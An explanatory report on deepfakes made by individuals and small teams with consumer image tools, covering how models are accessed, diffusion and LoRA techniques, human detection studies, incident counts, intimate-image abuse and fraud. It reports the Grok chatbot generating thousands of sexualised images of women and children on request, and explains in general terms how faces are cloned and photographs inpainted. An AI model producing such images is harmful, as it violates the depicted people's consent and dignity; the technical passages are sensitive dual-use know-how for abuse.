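# Deepfakes made by individuals and small teams with consumer image tools, and how they differ from state disinformation

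## What consumer image tools do, and why they are called dual-use

A consumer image tool is a service, app or downloadable model that lets a person without special training generate or edit realistic images or video. Examples in late 2026 include the image functions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana models, which run in the Gemini app. Many of these tools take a photograph and a written instruction, and return the photograph with the requested change made and the rest mostly unchanged.

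Consumer image tools can change the clothing in a photograph, and online shops use this to show a garment on a model. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 by purpose and found that changes to clothing were among the most common requests in the e-commerce group. In late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to "put a bikini on her", a request that a swimwear shop could also make about a model it had hired. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children and posted them directly in the comments, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

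A function is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Legitimate and harmful uses of image tools can be hard to tell apart because they may involve the same instruction and even the same photograph.

### Where the harm lies

Much of what people ask these tools to do is mundane. Of the 133 edit requests in *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing their own photographs with generative AI, 62 altered something already in the picture ("Change the boy's face to the smile face"), 33 added something and 29 removed something ("Remove the people in the background"). *REALEDIT* (2025), a dataset of image edits drawn from Reddit, includes a photograph of a man in a cowboy hat holding a gun beside a woman in a feather boa, with the instruction to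 remove the woman. The photograph is probably a costume souvenir, but the same edit to a photograph of a real confrontation would hide a witness or a victim.

An image file often doesn't show whether an edit is legitimate or abusive, because the pixels don't record whether the person pictured consented. A tool receives the same image when a woman uploads a portrait of herself as when a classmate uploads a copy taken from her social media page.

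Context can be just as hard to recover. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines 4chan, an anonymous message board where users ask one another to "nudify" women (make a clothed person appear naked). To identify these requests, the researchers gave a language model the opening post of each thread and explained that an ordinary clothed photograph posted with little or no text is usually a request for nudification. An image tool that later receives the photograph doesn't have the thread, which shows a human reader what the poster wants.

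How someone presents an image after making it also matters. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found viral uses that include screenshots of football broadcasts with a particular fan in the picture, and scenes of crying with a celebrity in a convenience store at night. Either is a joke between friends, but the football screenshot becomes false evidence of where somebody was if a caption passes it off as a real broadcast frame.

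Some requests are suspicious from their wording alone, and a company can refuse them. "Take her clothes off", another instruction that users gave Grok, is an example. Requests are harder to judge when someone with permission and someone without it would type the same words.

The share of use that is harmful is unclear. Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped conversations whose purpose they could not determine and kept recreational ones only if they matched known social media trends. Their results are a good guide to ordinary use but cannot be used to estimate misuse.

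### Who can see a request

What a company can do about a request depends largely on where the model runs and who stands between it and the user.

A hosted service runs on the model owner's servers, and the user reaches it through a website or app. Every photograph and instruction passes through those servers, so the company can inspect a request, refuse it, and keep a record tied to an account. The Gemini study gives some idea of what a company can learn this way. Google used software to group the conversations and answer 21 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the user had asked to erase a person from the scene. Google held the records of these conversations but chose to limit how the study used them. No researcher read an individual prompt or looked at an image, and the team released its statistics under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published totals reveal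 almost nothing about any single conversation.

Other apps provide an interface to somebody else's model. The developer buys access through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another, and the app forwards whatever the user types. The programmer Simon Willison built a small tool of this kind. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), he gave it a line chart and the instruction to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully", and OpenAI's model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it. Both the app's developer and the model's owner can refuse or log a request. The developer may know who the user is, but the model's owner, who receives the picture and the words, may know only the developer's account.

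The company that owns an image model can also build the app that uses it, as Google did with Google Pics, an editor that takes plain-language commands. In November 2026, Google moved the app to a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, which improved all its existing editing features at once, as Gangwar reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026).

Outsiders may be unable to tell which arrangement an app uses. Ding and colleagues point out that current nudifier apps advertise generative AI without naming the underlying model, so a victim who wants to complain to the model's owner may not know who that is. Restricting one route to a model also does little if its owner leaves others open. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the Grok chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same abilities through Grok's website, its mobile app and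 other parts of X.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and run the model. When a person runs it on their own computer, nobody else sees the request, and no company can refuse or log it. Someone can also run an open-weight model as a website for others. That operator can see, refuse and log requests, but may not want to. People who download such models can also retrain them for a narrow purpose and share the result. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants, most of them sexual, on sites where developers exchange models.

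One company can offer all of these kinds of access. Ideogram, which makes image models, lists ready-made apps (such as an object remover), an API for developers, and links to its Ideogram 4 model on the download sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Whether the company could notice a given edit depends on which kind of access the user chose.

### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user published intimate material fabricated by swapping faces. Researchers have since used it in conflicting senses. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, gathered 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a definition, explicit or implied, in 659 of them. They compared the definitions by whose identity appears, whether the maker means to deceive, and how much of the material changes.

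| Point of comparison | What papers count as a deepfake | Papers, of 659 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One person's identity transferred to another | 628 |
| | The same person with altered features | 60 |
| | A wholly invented person | 39 |
| Intent | Deceptive | 624 |
| | Non-deceptive | 110 |
| Extent of change | The whole identity or scene | 519 |
| | Selected features only | 193 |

A language model sorted the papers. Liu and colleagues reviewed 120 of them by hand because the model's reasoning and its answer disagreed. The exact counts are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the broad pattern would hold even with many errors.

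The most common definition of a deepfake, which appears in 470 papers, combines a complete transfer of identity with an intent to deceive. "Put a bikini on her" fits this definition badly because the woman keeps her own face, only her clothes change, and the person who makes the image may not be trying to fool anyone. A rule or statistic based on this definition could miss one of the most widespread abuses of these tools.

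From here on, this report uses "deepfake" in a broader sense, to mean AI-made or AI-altered media that realistically shows a person or event in a way that did not happen. The definition does not depend on the maker's intent or on whether the media does harm. Satire counts if it looks real, even if it is labeled, and so does an invented explosion with nobody in the frame. Strictly speaking, the boy's added smile counts too. A selfie turned into an oil painting does not, because nobody would mistake it for a record of something that happened.

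Many misleading pictures fall outside the definition because they were made without AI. Someone can crop a photograph, retouch it by hand, or post it unaltered with the wrong date and place. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief the Washington think tank published about a week before the 2024 US presidential election, judged that such methods were still highly effective and fairly easy ways to spread false narratives, which limited the added value of AI for that purpose. It judged that AI offered a much larger advantage in financial fraud. The assessment of editing is probably out of date, since AI tools can now alter a real photograph from a one-sentence instruction, but the point about reusing old pictures still holds because writing a false caption takes no effort.

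### Small teams and states

Very different people and groups use the same software. CSIS says cheaper generation has made deception feasible for extremist organisations, organised crime groups and lone individuals, among others. It also describes state-affiliated operations that spread synthetic images and videos around elections in Europe and Taiwan and around the 2023 Maui wildfires.

This report distinguishes small teams from state disinformation campaigns by sponsorship. "Small team" here means one person or a small group acting without a government's direction or money. A state disinformation campaign is a sustained, covert effort to mislead an audience, directed or paid for by a government. Neither definition depends on the tool or the quality of the result, so a viewer cannot tell from a picture alone whether a small team or a state campaign made it.

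The two categories do not cover everyone. For example, a politician's office that posts an AI picture under its own name is not acting covertly. Contractors with hidden clients, unpaid volunteers who take up a government's themes, and commercial networks too large to call small teams fall between the two categories.

### From face swaps to the tools of late 2026

Modern image generation owes much to generative adversarial networks. According to Yazdani, Singh and colleagues in *Generative AI in Depth* (2025), these date from 2014 and use one neural network to make images and a second to try to tell them from real ones. Three years later, face-faking technology reached hobbyists. Reddit's "deepfakes" forum, whose members put celebrities' faces onto pornographic performers, had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. The early programs required real technical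 skill and gave uneven results, according to Ding and colleagues. DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, removed most of the need for skill and drew over 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

In the 2020s, general-purpose generators overtook these single-purpose programs. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. In March 2023 a Reddit user, Pablo Xavier, posted generated images of Pope Francis in a Balenciaga coat that many viewers took for photographs. That May a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread widely enough to cause a brief dip in the US stock market, according to CSIS.

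Image tools then began to let users edit by conversation. Google's Nano Banana, released in late 2025, could blend several reference photographs into one image and keep a person looking the same from picture to picture. People made more than 200 million images with it in the first week and more than 50 billion by May 2026, according to Tucker-Ray and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* introduced a model on 30 September 2025 that generated video with matching dialogue and sound effects, along with an app for making and sharing the clips. The company withdrew the product on 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the withdrawal to a wider cutback of projects that used too much server capacity, while xAI and Google were continuing to pursue video.

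As of November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page lists Nano Banana for images, Veo for video with sound, and Gemini Omni, which the company bills as a way to "create anything from anything". OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the company's newest image tool, which can also animate a still picture as a GIF. OpenAI says ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API together produce 4 billion images a week. That total includes logos and party invitations as well as any images meant to deceive.

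## How one person can make a convincing fake

A convincing fake photograph used to require a specialist because somebody had to match the light, perspective and texture by hand. An image model now does the matching, while the user supplies words or pictures and decides whether to keep the result.

Diffusion is the best documented way to build an image-generating model, because the developers of open-weight families such as Stable Diffusion have published their methods. Companies that offer hosted tools publish much less, and some of their tools may combine diffusion with other techniques.

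### Making a picture out of noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that a training program has deliberately spoiled. The program takes a real picture and mixes in random noise, sometimes a light speckle and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. At noise level t, the mixture is

xₜ = √(aₜ) · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

Here x₀ is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and e is a list of random numbers of the same length. aₜ sets the balance between them. It is close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the mixture is almost all picture, and close to 0 at the highest, where it is almost all noise. The square roots keep the mixture's values in roughly the same range at every level.

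The model receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts e. The training program generated the noise, so it can measure the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that difference, and repeats the process with an enormous number of pictures.

A model that can predict the noise can also recover the picture, because the formula can be reversed. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5, a noise value of −1 and aₜ = 0.64 gives a mixture of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the model correctly predicts −1, subtracting the noise and rescaling gives (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, the original value.

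When an image is very noisy, the model can only roughly predict the noise, because many different pictures could lie underneath. Removing all the predicted noise at once would give a blur. To generate a picture, the program therefore starts with pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones fill in details such as skin and fabric. The basic method needs hundreds or thousands of steps per picture, according to Yazdani and colleagues, though researchers have since found ways to speed it up.

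An image model generates a picture from noise with no original underneath, so the result is usually new. But the model sometimes reproduces parts of a training picture. For *Synthetic Image Generation in Cyber Influence Operations*, a Swiss study of how propagandists might use these models, Mathys, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained one on photographs of a rocket launcher. Several of its outputs repeated the flag, the wall and the orange colouring of one probable source photograph.

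Text can steer the process because the model also receives captions during training, and its noise estimates come to depend on them. Many systems strengthen the effect by making two estimates at each step, one with the user's description and one without:

guided estimate = plain estimate + w × (text estimate − plain estimate)

When w is greater than 1, the program exaggerates the difference the words make. Pictures then follow the description more closely but usually vary less.

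A reference picture can steer generation much as a text prompt does. A second network turns the picture into numbers, which the diffusion model uses alongside the text at every step. With ControlNet, a method that Mathys and colleagues used, the reference can be just the outlines of a photograph. The new picture follows those outlines but changes everything inside them.

### Keeping the same face

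A written description of a face fits many people, so an image model given only a description rarely produces the same person twice. The exceptions are people so famous that the model was trained on many captioned photographs of them.

Reference conditioning is now the simplest way to keep a person's face consistent across generated images, because the user doesn't have to train anything. A network converts the reference picture into numbers, which are similar for two photographs of the same person even if the pose and lighting differ. The diffusion model can then use these numbers to keep the face the same while the text prompt changes the clothes or the setting.

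With an open-weight model, a person can also teach the model a new face. DreamBooth, a method that Mathys and colleagues describe, ties a person or object to a unique word with the help of a few example pictures. Retraining a whole model this way means adjusting billions of numbers, so hobbyists usually train an adapter instead. The most common kind uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

W′ = W + BA

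W is one of the model's large matrices, or tables of numbers. Training keeps W fixed and adjusts only B and A, two much smaller matrices whose product has the same dimensions as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many as W holds.

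An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make to the model. A low rank is often enough because the model can already draw faces and only needs to learn what distinguishes one person's. The adapter file contains a pair of thin matrices for each large matrix it alters, but it is still small enough to share easily, so the rules of the sites that host adapters matter.

Adapters don't always improve a likeness. Mathys and colleagues trained one on 52 photographs of Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, and saw little or no improvement. They got the same result with Bill Gates, whom the model could already draw well. They warned that this would not hold for lesser-known people, about whom a model starts with no information.

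Face-swapping, the older method, typically uses one encoder, which compresses a face into a short code, and two decoders, each of which learns to rebuild one person's face from that code. Because both people share the encoder, the code comes to represent what their pictures have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder learns the features that make one person recognisable. To make the swap, the program passes the first person's code through the second person's decoder. This produces the second person's face with the first person's expression, and the program blends that face into the original frame.

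A face swap keeps the original performer's body, hair and surroundings, and a poor blend shows at the edge of the face. The classic design also needs many pictures of both people and must be retrained for every pair. Later programs removed most of that work by taking the identity from a reference picture.

### Why edited photographs often convince better

In a fully generated scene, everything has to look right, including the shadows, the lettering on signs and the people in the background. Someone who knows the place can also check the scene against it. In an edited photograph, most of these details are real. The model generates only a chosen region, a technique known as inpainting, and uses the rest of the picture as its reference. According to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), such edits are so effective for deception because they preserve the surrounding context.

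Mathys and colleagues made pictures of tanks in recognisable parts of Kharkiv, Ukraine, by adding the tanks to real photographs of the city. Their 2024 results took repeated attempts and still had obvious faults, such as vehicles without shadows.

Experiments with viewers mostly support the idea. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Microsoft online quiz in which about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements. Players were right 62% of the time overall, but less than half the time on real photographs in which AI had replaced one object. The comparison is rough because the quiz did not match the different kinds of picture for difficulty. The AI also replaced each object with a new version of the same thing, which may be easier to miss than a change that alters the meaning of a scene.

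*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which 153 participants correctly identified 71.6% of real pictures and 63.8% of edited ones. Inpainting software often makes very slight changes outside the edited area, and when the researchers restored the original pixels there, the score on edited pictures fell to 56.2%. Some viewers had apparently been noticing these slight changes rather than the edit itself.

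A viewer may look at the altered part of a picture and still not recognise it as fake. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), which used webcams to follow the gaze of 59 people as they judged pictures, treats noticing an altered area and recognising it as fake as two separate stages.

### Video and voices

A video model works on many frames together so that details, such as the buttons on a coat, stay consistent from one moment to the next. This involves far more data than a single picture, so developers usually compress it first. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) describes a model that shrinks the data by a factor of 192 and can generate five seconds of video in two seconds on a data-centre chip.

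Lip-redrawing is inpainting guided by sound instead of text. The software starts with real footage and a new soundtrack. In each frame it generates a mouth that fits the speech, using the rest of the face and the neighbouring frames as references. The speaker's eyes, gestures and surroundings stay as they were filmed.

The new soundtrack can come from voice cloning, which resembles reference conditioning. One network turns a recording into numbers that describe the speaker's voice, largely apart from the words spoken. A second network uses those numbers as a reference to generate new speech from text. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, cited by Sarfraz and colleagues, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. Some recent video models generate the picture, speech and matching lip movements together, so a maker no longer needs a separate program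 for each.

The advantage of starting with real material is less clear in video. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people short silent clips. Viewers recognised as AI-made 49% of clips that extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, 43% of clips generated from text alone, and 79% of clips animated from a still picture. However, the researchers mostly used a different model for each technique, so differences in model quality may explain the results better than the techniques do.

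### Making many and keeping the best

One person can get a convincing fake from a model whose typical output is poor, because they can generate many images and discard the failures. Suppose only 5% of attempts are convincing. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On average, it takes 20 attempts to get a convincing image, which costs 80 cents at 4 cents per attempt.

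This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the model consistently gets a particular uniform wrong, all 50 pictures may share the mistake. The maker also has to recognise the good one, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the uniform should look like. If the success rate were 1%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would drop to about 40% and the expected cost would rise to four dollars.

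Researchers who need convincing fakes select them too. Mathys and colleagues chose each of their best rocket-launcher pictures from a batch of 16, and still found irregular tyre treads when they looked closely. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each description several times and kept the most realistic pictures of men and women. The 165 people who tried to tell them from real photographs were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pavão defends the selection by arguing that people who post such pictures online also choose their best. The experiment had no group that saw unselected pictures, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from selection.

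Selecting the best output doesn't help in a live conversation, where the other person sees every frame. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people held video conversations with AI agents and afterwards estimated how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI. Ten seconds or less was the answer from 80.5%, while 1% had not realised at all. The most common clues were unnatural movement and the sound of the voice. These agents also had to come up with their own replies, so a human speaking through a generated face might go undetected for longer.

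### How well people spot fakes

Researchers have tested viewers on very different material. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits from two popular tools, while *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from five generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, with legal disputes in mind. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used video clips with sound from two older collections of deepfakes. The viewers in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) were analysts employed by the US government.

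| Study | Participants | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mixed pictures, tested in 2024 | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 32 analysts | Pictures of people, tested in 2024 | 72% before training |
| Pavão | 165 | Hand-picked pictures of people | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% |
| Guo and colleagues | 524 | Faces from five generators | 57% to 89% before training, depending on the generator |
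| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Evidence-style photographs | 65% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Short silent videos | 60% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | Videos with sound | 63% and 60% on first viewing |

The high scores are for faces, and style seems to be a large part of the reason. Guo and colleagues found an overly perfect look in more than half of the faces they made with GPT-5, and people identified 75% to 82% of the pictures in that test correctly. They identified only 57% to 58% correctly with StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020 whose output looks more like ordinary snapshots. So a newer model's images are not always harder to spot, at least in its default style.

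Tan and colleagues removed much of that polish. They had a language model describe real evidence photographs, including their bad lighting and clutter, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. They used the first successful picture each time. People spotted 93% of the fakes from the generator that was easiest to detect and 48.5% of those from the hardest, which is no better than guessing. These rates are probably a better guide to fakes that imitate amateur photographs than the 85% for portraits.

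How impressive a score is also depends on the share of AI-made pictures in the test. Two thirds of the portraits in Kim and Kim's collection were AI-made, so someone who answered "AI" every time could expect to score about 67%. Someone who did the same in the Microsoft quiz would have beaten the average player.

People make mistakes about genuine pictures too. Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment rejected 36% of the real photographs and 51% of the real receipts. In the Microsoft quiz, the picture that fooled the most people was a genuine photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% of players got right. Its unusual light and a helicopter's apparently frozen rotor blades made it look artificial.

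People are no better at judging videos than ordinary pictures. In *SynthForensics* (2026), people watched pairs of videos and could mark either, both or neither as fake. When a synthetic video of a person appeared beside genuine footage, they marked the synthetic one only 40.2% of the time. Participants in Hashmi and colleagues' study overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Even when they saw every video again after learning the right answers, their accuracy reached only 68%.

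Training can help, but it seems to work best when it covers the generator that made the fake. Half an hour of instruction raised the analysts' score by 9 points, mainly because they rejected fewer real pictures, but the margin of error is wide because there were only 32 of them. Guo and colleagues trained some people on the typical faults of GPT-5 faces, and their score rose from 82% to 94%. General training on all five generators made almost no difference to GPT-5 scores and lowered the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces from 88% to 81%. Outside an experiment, a viewer rarely knows which generator to prepare for.

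People are probably worse at spotting fakes in everyday life than most of these figures suggest, because the participants knew that some of the material was fake, while people scrolling through a feed are usually not looking for fakes. Many of them are also using a phone, and Kim and Kim found that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points for every additional year of age, compared with 0.2 points on computers. The generators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so people may find the output of late 2026 even harder to recognise, especially from makers who avoid the polished look.

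### What the tools do not supply

Outside an experiment, people see a picture with a caption, posted by a particular account at a particular time. Whoever posts a fake still has to choose all three well, and a better image model does little to help with that.

In December 2025, shortly after a minor earthquake in England, an account posted an AI-generated picture of serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had completed safety inspections, and 32 services ran late. The earthquake made the damage believable, and Network Rail could not safely keep trains running while it checked. Without the earthquake, the picture would probably have caused less trouble.

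A credible story also depends on what the audience already knows. Mathys and colleagues considered a scenario in which activists use fake pictures of executives to discredit polluting companies. They dropped the scenario partly because they thought few executives were well known enough for such a picture to hurt the company.

An audience may be the hardest thing for one person to get. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit around the vote. Software classified 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, but the politically harmful ones received only 0.12% of all views on X. Most accounts that posted many deepfakes had few followers. The software had missed about a fifth of the fakes in an earlier test, so the true share of views may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to be substantial.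 Realistic imitations of news photographs were less common but drew more views than most other political deepfakes. Someone with few followers still needs a larger account or a newsroom to spread such a fake.

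## What individuals and small teams make, and what effect it has

Most of the documented harm from small teams' deepfakes comes from four uses: non-consensual intimate images, impersonation for fraud, engagement farming (posting material, true or not, to earn money from views) and political fakes. These uses need audiences of different sizes. A student who makes a sexual image of a classmate can do harm by showing it to five people, and a fraudster needs only one person to pay. Someone who earns money from views needs a large audience, and someone who wants to influence an election usually does too.

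*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to sort such cases. They collected 191 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and named ten tactics that exploit what generative AI can do. Three concern the depiction of people. "Impersonation" means acting as a real person in real time, "appropriated likeness" means showing a real person in a fixed scene that never happened, and "sockpuppeting" means inventing a person. Sexual images of adults and of children are each a separate category. "Falsification" covers invented events, places and documents, and the remaining tactics concern copied works and brands, mass production and targeting.

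The most common tactics in these reports were manipulating a person's likeness and falsifying evidence, and most cases took little technical skill. The tactic alone doesn't reveal the purpose, since an altered photograph of a celebrity can be used to sell a fake investment, earn money from views or support a candidate.

### Counting incidents

In its *2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report*, published in August 2026, Resemble AI counted 821 deepfake incidents in the first half of the year. The company, which sells tools for generating and detecting synthetic media, based its count on 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. About one in six incidents involved sexual images of adults or children.

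Resemble AI also runs a public list, the *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, which gives an idea of how cases get into such a count. It contains only publicly reported incidents. Readers can propose one by submitting a link to a news article, and staff check each submission before adding it.

Before an incident can enter the count, someone has to notice the fake, tell a reporter and interest an editor. Incidents involving famous people, large sums or odd stories are therefore more likely to appear than those involving teenagers who tell nobody or companies that would rather not admit they paid a fraudster.

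Uneven press coverage can greatly distort victim counts based on news reports. Suppose 10,000 private people and 100 celebrities are victims in some month, and the press covers 0.5% of the private cases and half of the celebrity ones. A count of the covered cases would show 50 of each. In Resemble AI's database, private individuals make up 34% of victims and public figures 33%, but those shares are weak evidence of who is most at risk.

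Incidents also vary enormously in size. According to the Riverfront Times, the 821 incidents involved about 3.46 million files. A single episode, in which Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images, would make up about 87% of them. These figures do not support the Tom's Guide headline linking Grok to most of the attacks, because most of the files may come from one incident.

Incident counts are inconsistent even within one company. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) counted 2,031 "verified" incidents in three months, but *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), from the same company, counted 1,567 for the whole year. The annual report reached its figure by merging 3,253 reported incidents, and the company may have merged duplicates less strictly for the quarterly one. IdentifAI, a rival detection company, found 3,165 incidents in March 2026 alone, according to Digiday's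 *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. The security firm DeepStrike tried to estimate the number of deepfakes online rather than incidents, and the computer scientist Siwei Lyu cites its result in Fortune (2025).

| Company | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | July to September 2025 | 2,031 incidents |
| Resemble AI | All of 2025 | 1,567 incidents |
| Resemble AI | January to June 2026 | 821 incidents |
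| IdentifAI | March 2026 | 3,165 incidents |
| DeepStrike | 2025 | About 8 million deepfakes online |

These numbers are also a poor guide to growth. DeepStrike reports annual growth "nearing 900%", but its estimates rise from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, which is an average fourfold rise each year, or 300% growth. Resemble AI's 821 incidents are only about 5% more than half of its 2025 total, but its database shows reported incidents doubling between the year to September 2025 and the year to September 2026.

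All three companies have a commercial interest in the threat, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the individual cases false. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), harms such as scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

### Non-consensual intimate images

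People make sexual images for their own use, to humiliate the person shown, or to sell. In July 2025, Resemble AI listed reports of male students using "nudify" apps on classmates in New Jersey, Texas, Iowa and four other parts of the United States. It also listed the case of a 29-year-old man in Denmark who had sold thousands of AI-generated sexual abuse images of children.

The developers of such apps have a commercial motive. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026), a weekly digest by Resemble AI's chief executive, an app called Kromix ran 32 advertisements on Meta's platforms. The advertisements were aimed only at men, and one used the likeness of a prominent female US politician.

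The maker needs little or no audience. The image may stay on one computer, pass between phones at a school, or go to a message board where someone requested it. Dedicated websites offer a larger audience. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a figure of up to 17 million hits a month for one of them.

Hawkins and colleagues also produced the best available count of the tools behind these images. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share image models, for variants that depict identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, most of them LoRA adapters and nearly all on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

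The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, using their names and descriptions. About 2,000 were deepfake variants, and 96% of those depicted women. None included any sign that the person depicted had consented. Making such a variant can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they judged each variant's purpose from its public description. Many descriptions contained words such as "sexy" or "porn", although both sites' terms forbid sexual images of real people. A maker who avoided such words would not show up in this part of the study.

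Download counts also don't measure how many images people make, since one person may never use an adapter they download while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The study left out adapters that circulate in private groups, and it could not cover nudify apps, which need only one photograph and no adapter. The number of victims could therefore be much larger than the number of adapters.

Surveys of young people also suggest that press counts miss most cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one. Neither figure measures the share of students who are victims, because hundreds of students can hear about the same image and "experienced" may include having seen one. Even so, the percentages seem too high for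 Resemble AI's database to be close to complete. It holds 273 incidents of non-consensual intimate images and 244 of child sexual abuse material from around the world and across all years.

#### Why belief is the wrong measure

A sexual fake can harm the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real. Many of the people who want these images know they are fake, such as a user who posts a clothed photograph on 4chan and asks for a nude version, or someone who uploads a classmate's portrait to an app that makes one. They want a sexual image of a particular person, and a good likeness is enough for that.

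The victim is harmed largely by losing control over whether other people see her in a sexual way. A label reading "made with AI" doesn't restore that control, because classmates who know the picture is synthetic can still stare at it, joke about it and pass it on, and she still has to attend class with them.

Suppose 100 students see a sexual image of a classmate that is labelled as fake, and none of them thinks it is real. A persuasion experiment would measure no effect, even though 100 people she knows have seen the image. Better measures would include how many people saw it, whether they know her, how long it stayed online, and whether she changed schools or stopped posting photographs of herself.

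A fake sexual image can do more harm when people believe it. An employer or relative who thinks the picture is real may punish the victim for something she never did, and a blackmailer can exploit her fear of that. But the image harms her even if nobody believes it, which is partly why Marchal and colleagues give sexual images separate categories. Companies generally forbid making these images, whatever the user does with them afterwards, whereas the acceptability of a fake photograph of a politician may depend on how someone presents it.

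People disagree more about an image that its maker never shows to anyone. One view is that harm requires some effect on the victim's life, so the image does no harm until it leaks or she finds out about it. Another is that making the image already wrongs her, because it uses her body for sexual purposes without her consent. The second view seems more convincing, partly because a victim who discovers hidden images of this kind is usually distressed by what has already happened as well as by the chance of a leak.

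### Impersonation for fraud

Fraudsters who use deepfakes usually exploit one person's likeness to take money from another. The *Deepfake Threat Report* from Resemble AI calls the person whose likeness appears the "target" and the person who suffers the harm the "victim". In an investment scam, the target is typically a politician or celebrity, and the victim is a stranger who trusts that person.

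Fraudsters can reach victims by buying advertisements. In August 2026, the US businessman Mark Cuban complained that Meta was still running AI-generated advertisements with his face and voice, according to Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026). Some of the advertisements sold fake diabetes cures to elderly people for hundreds of dollars.

Makers can also contact people directly. In September 2025, a 72-year-old woman in Hyderabad received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from her sister-in-law, then heard a voice she recognised, and lost 197,000 rupees. Investigators believe the fraudsters had cloned the relative's voice. This kind of fraud requires a telephone number and some knowledge of the family, but no following.

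A fake doesn't always have to be good. An Ohio man sent $70 in gift cards to have a car delivered after watching a fake video of the singer Jelly Roll telling him he had won it. The driving licence in the video read "Jolly Roll". A fraudster who contacts thousands of people can ignore everyone who notices the mistake.

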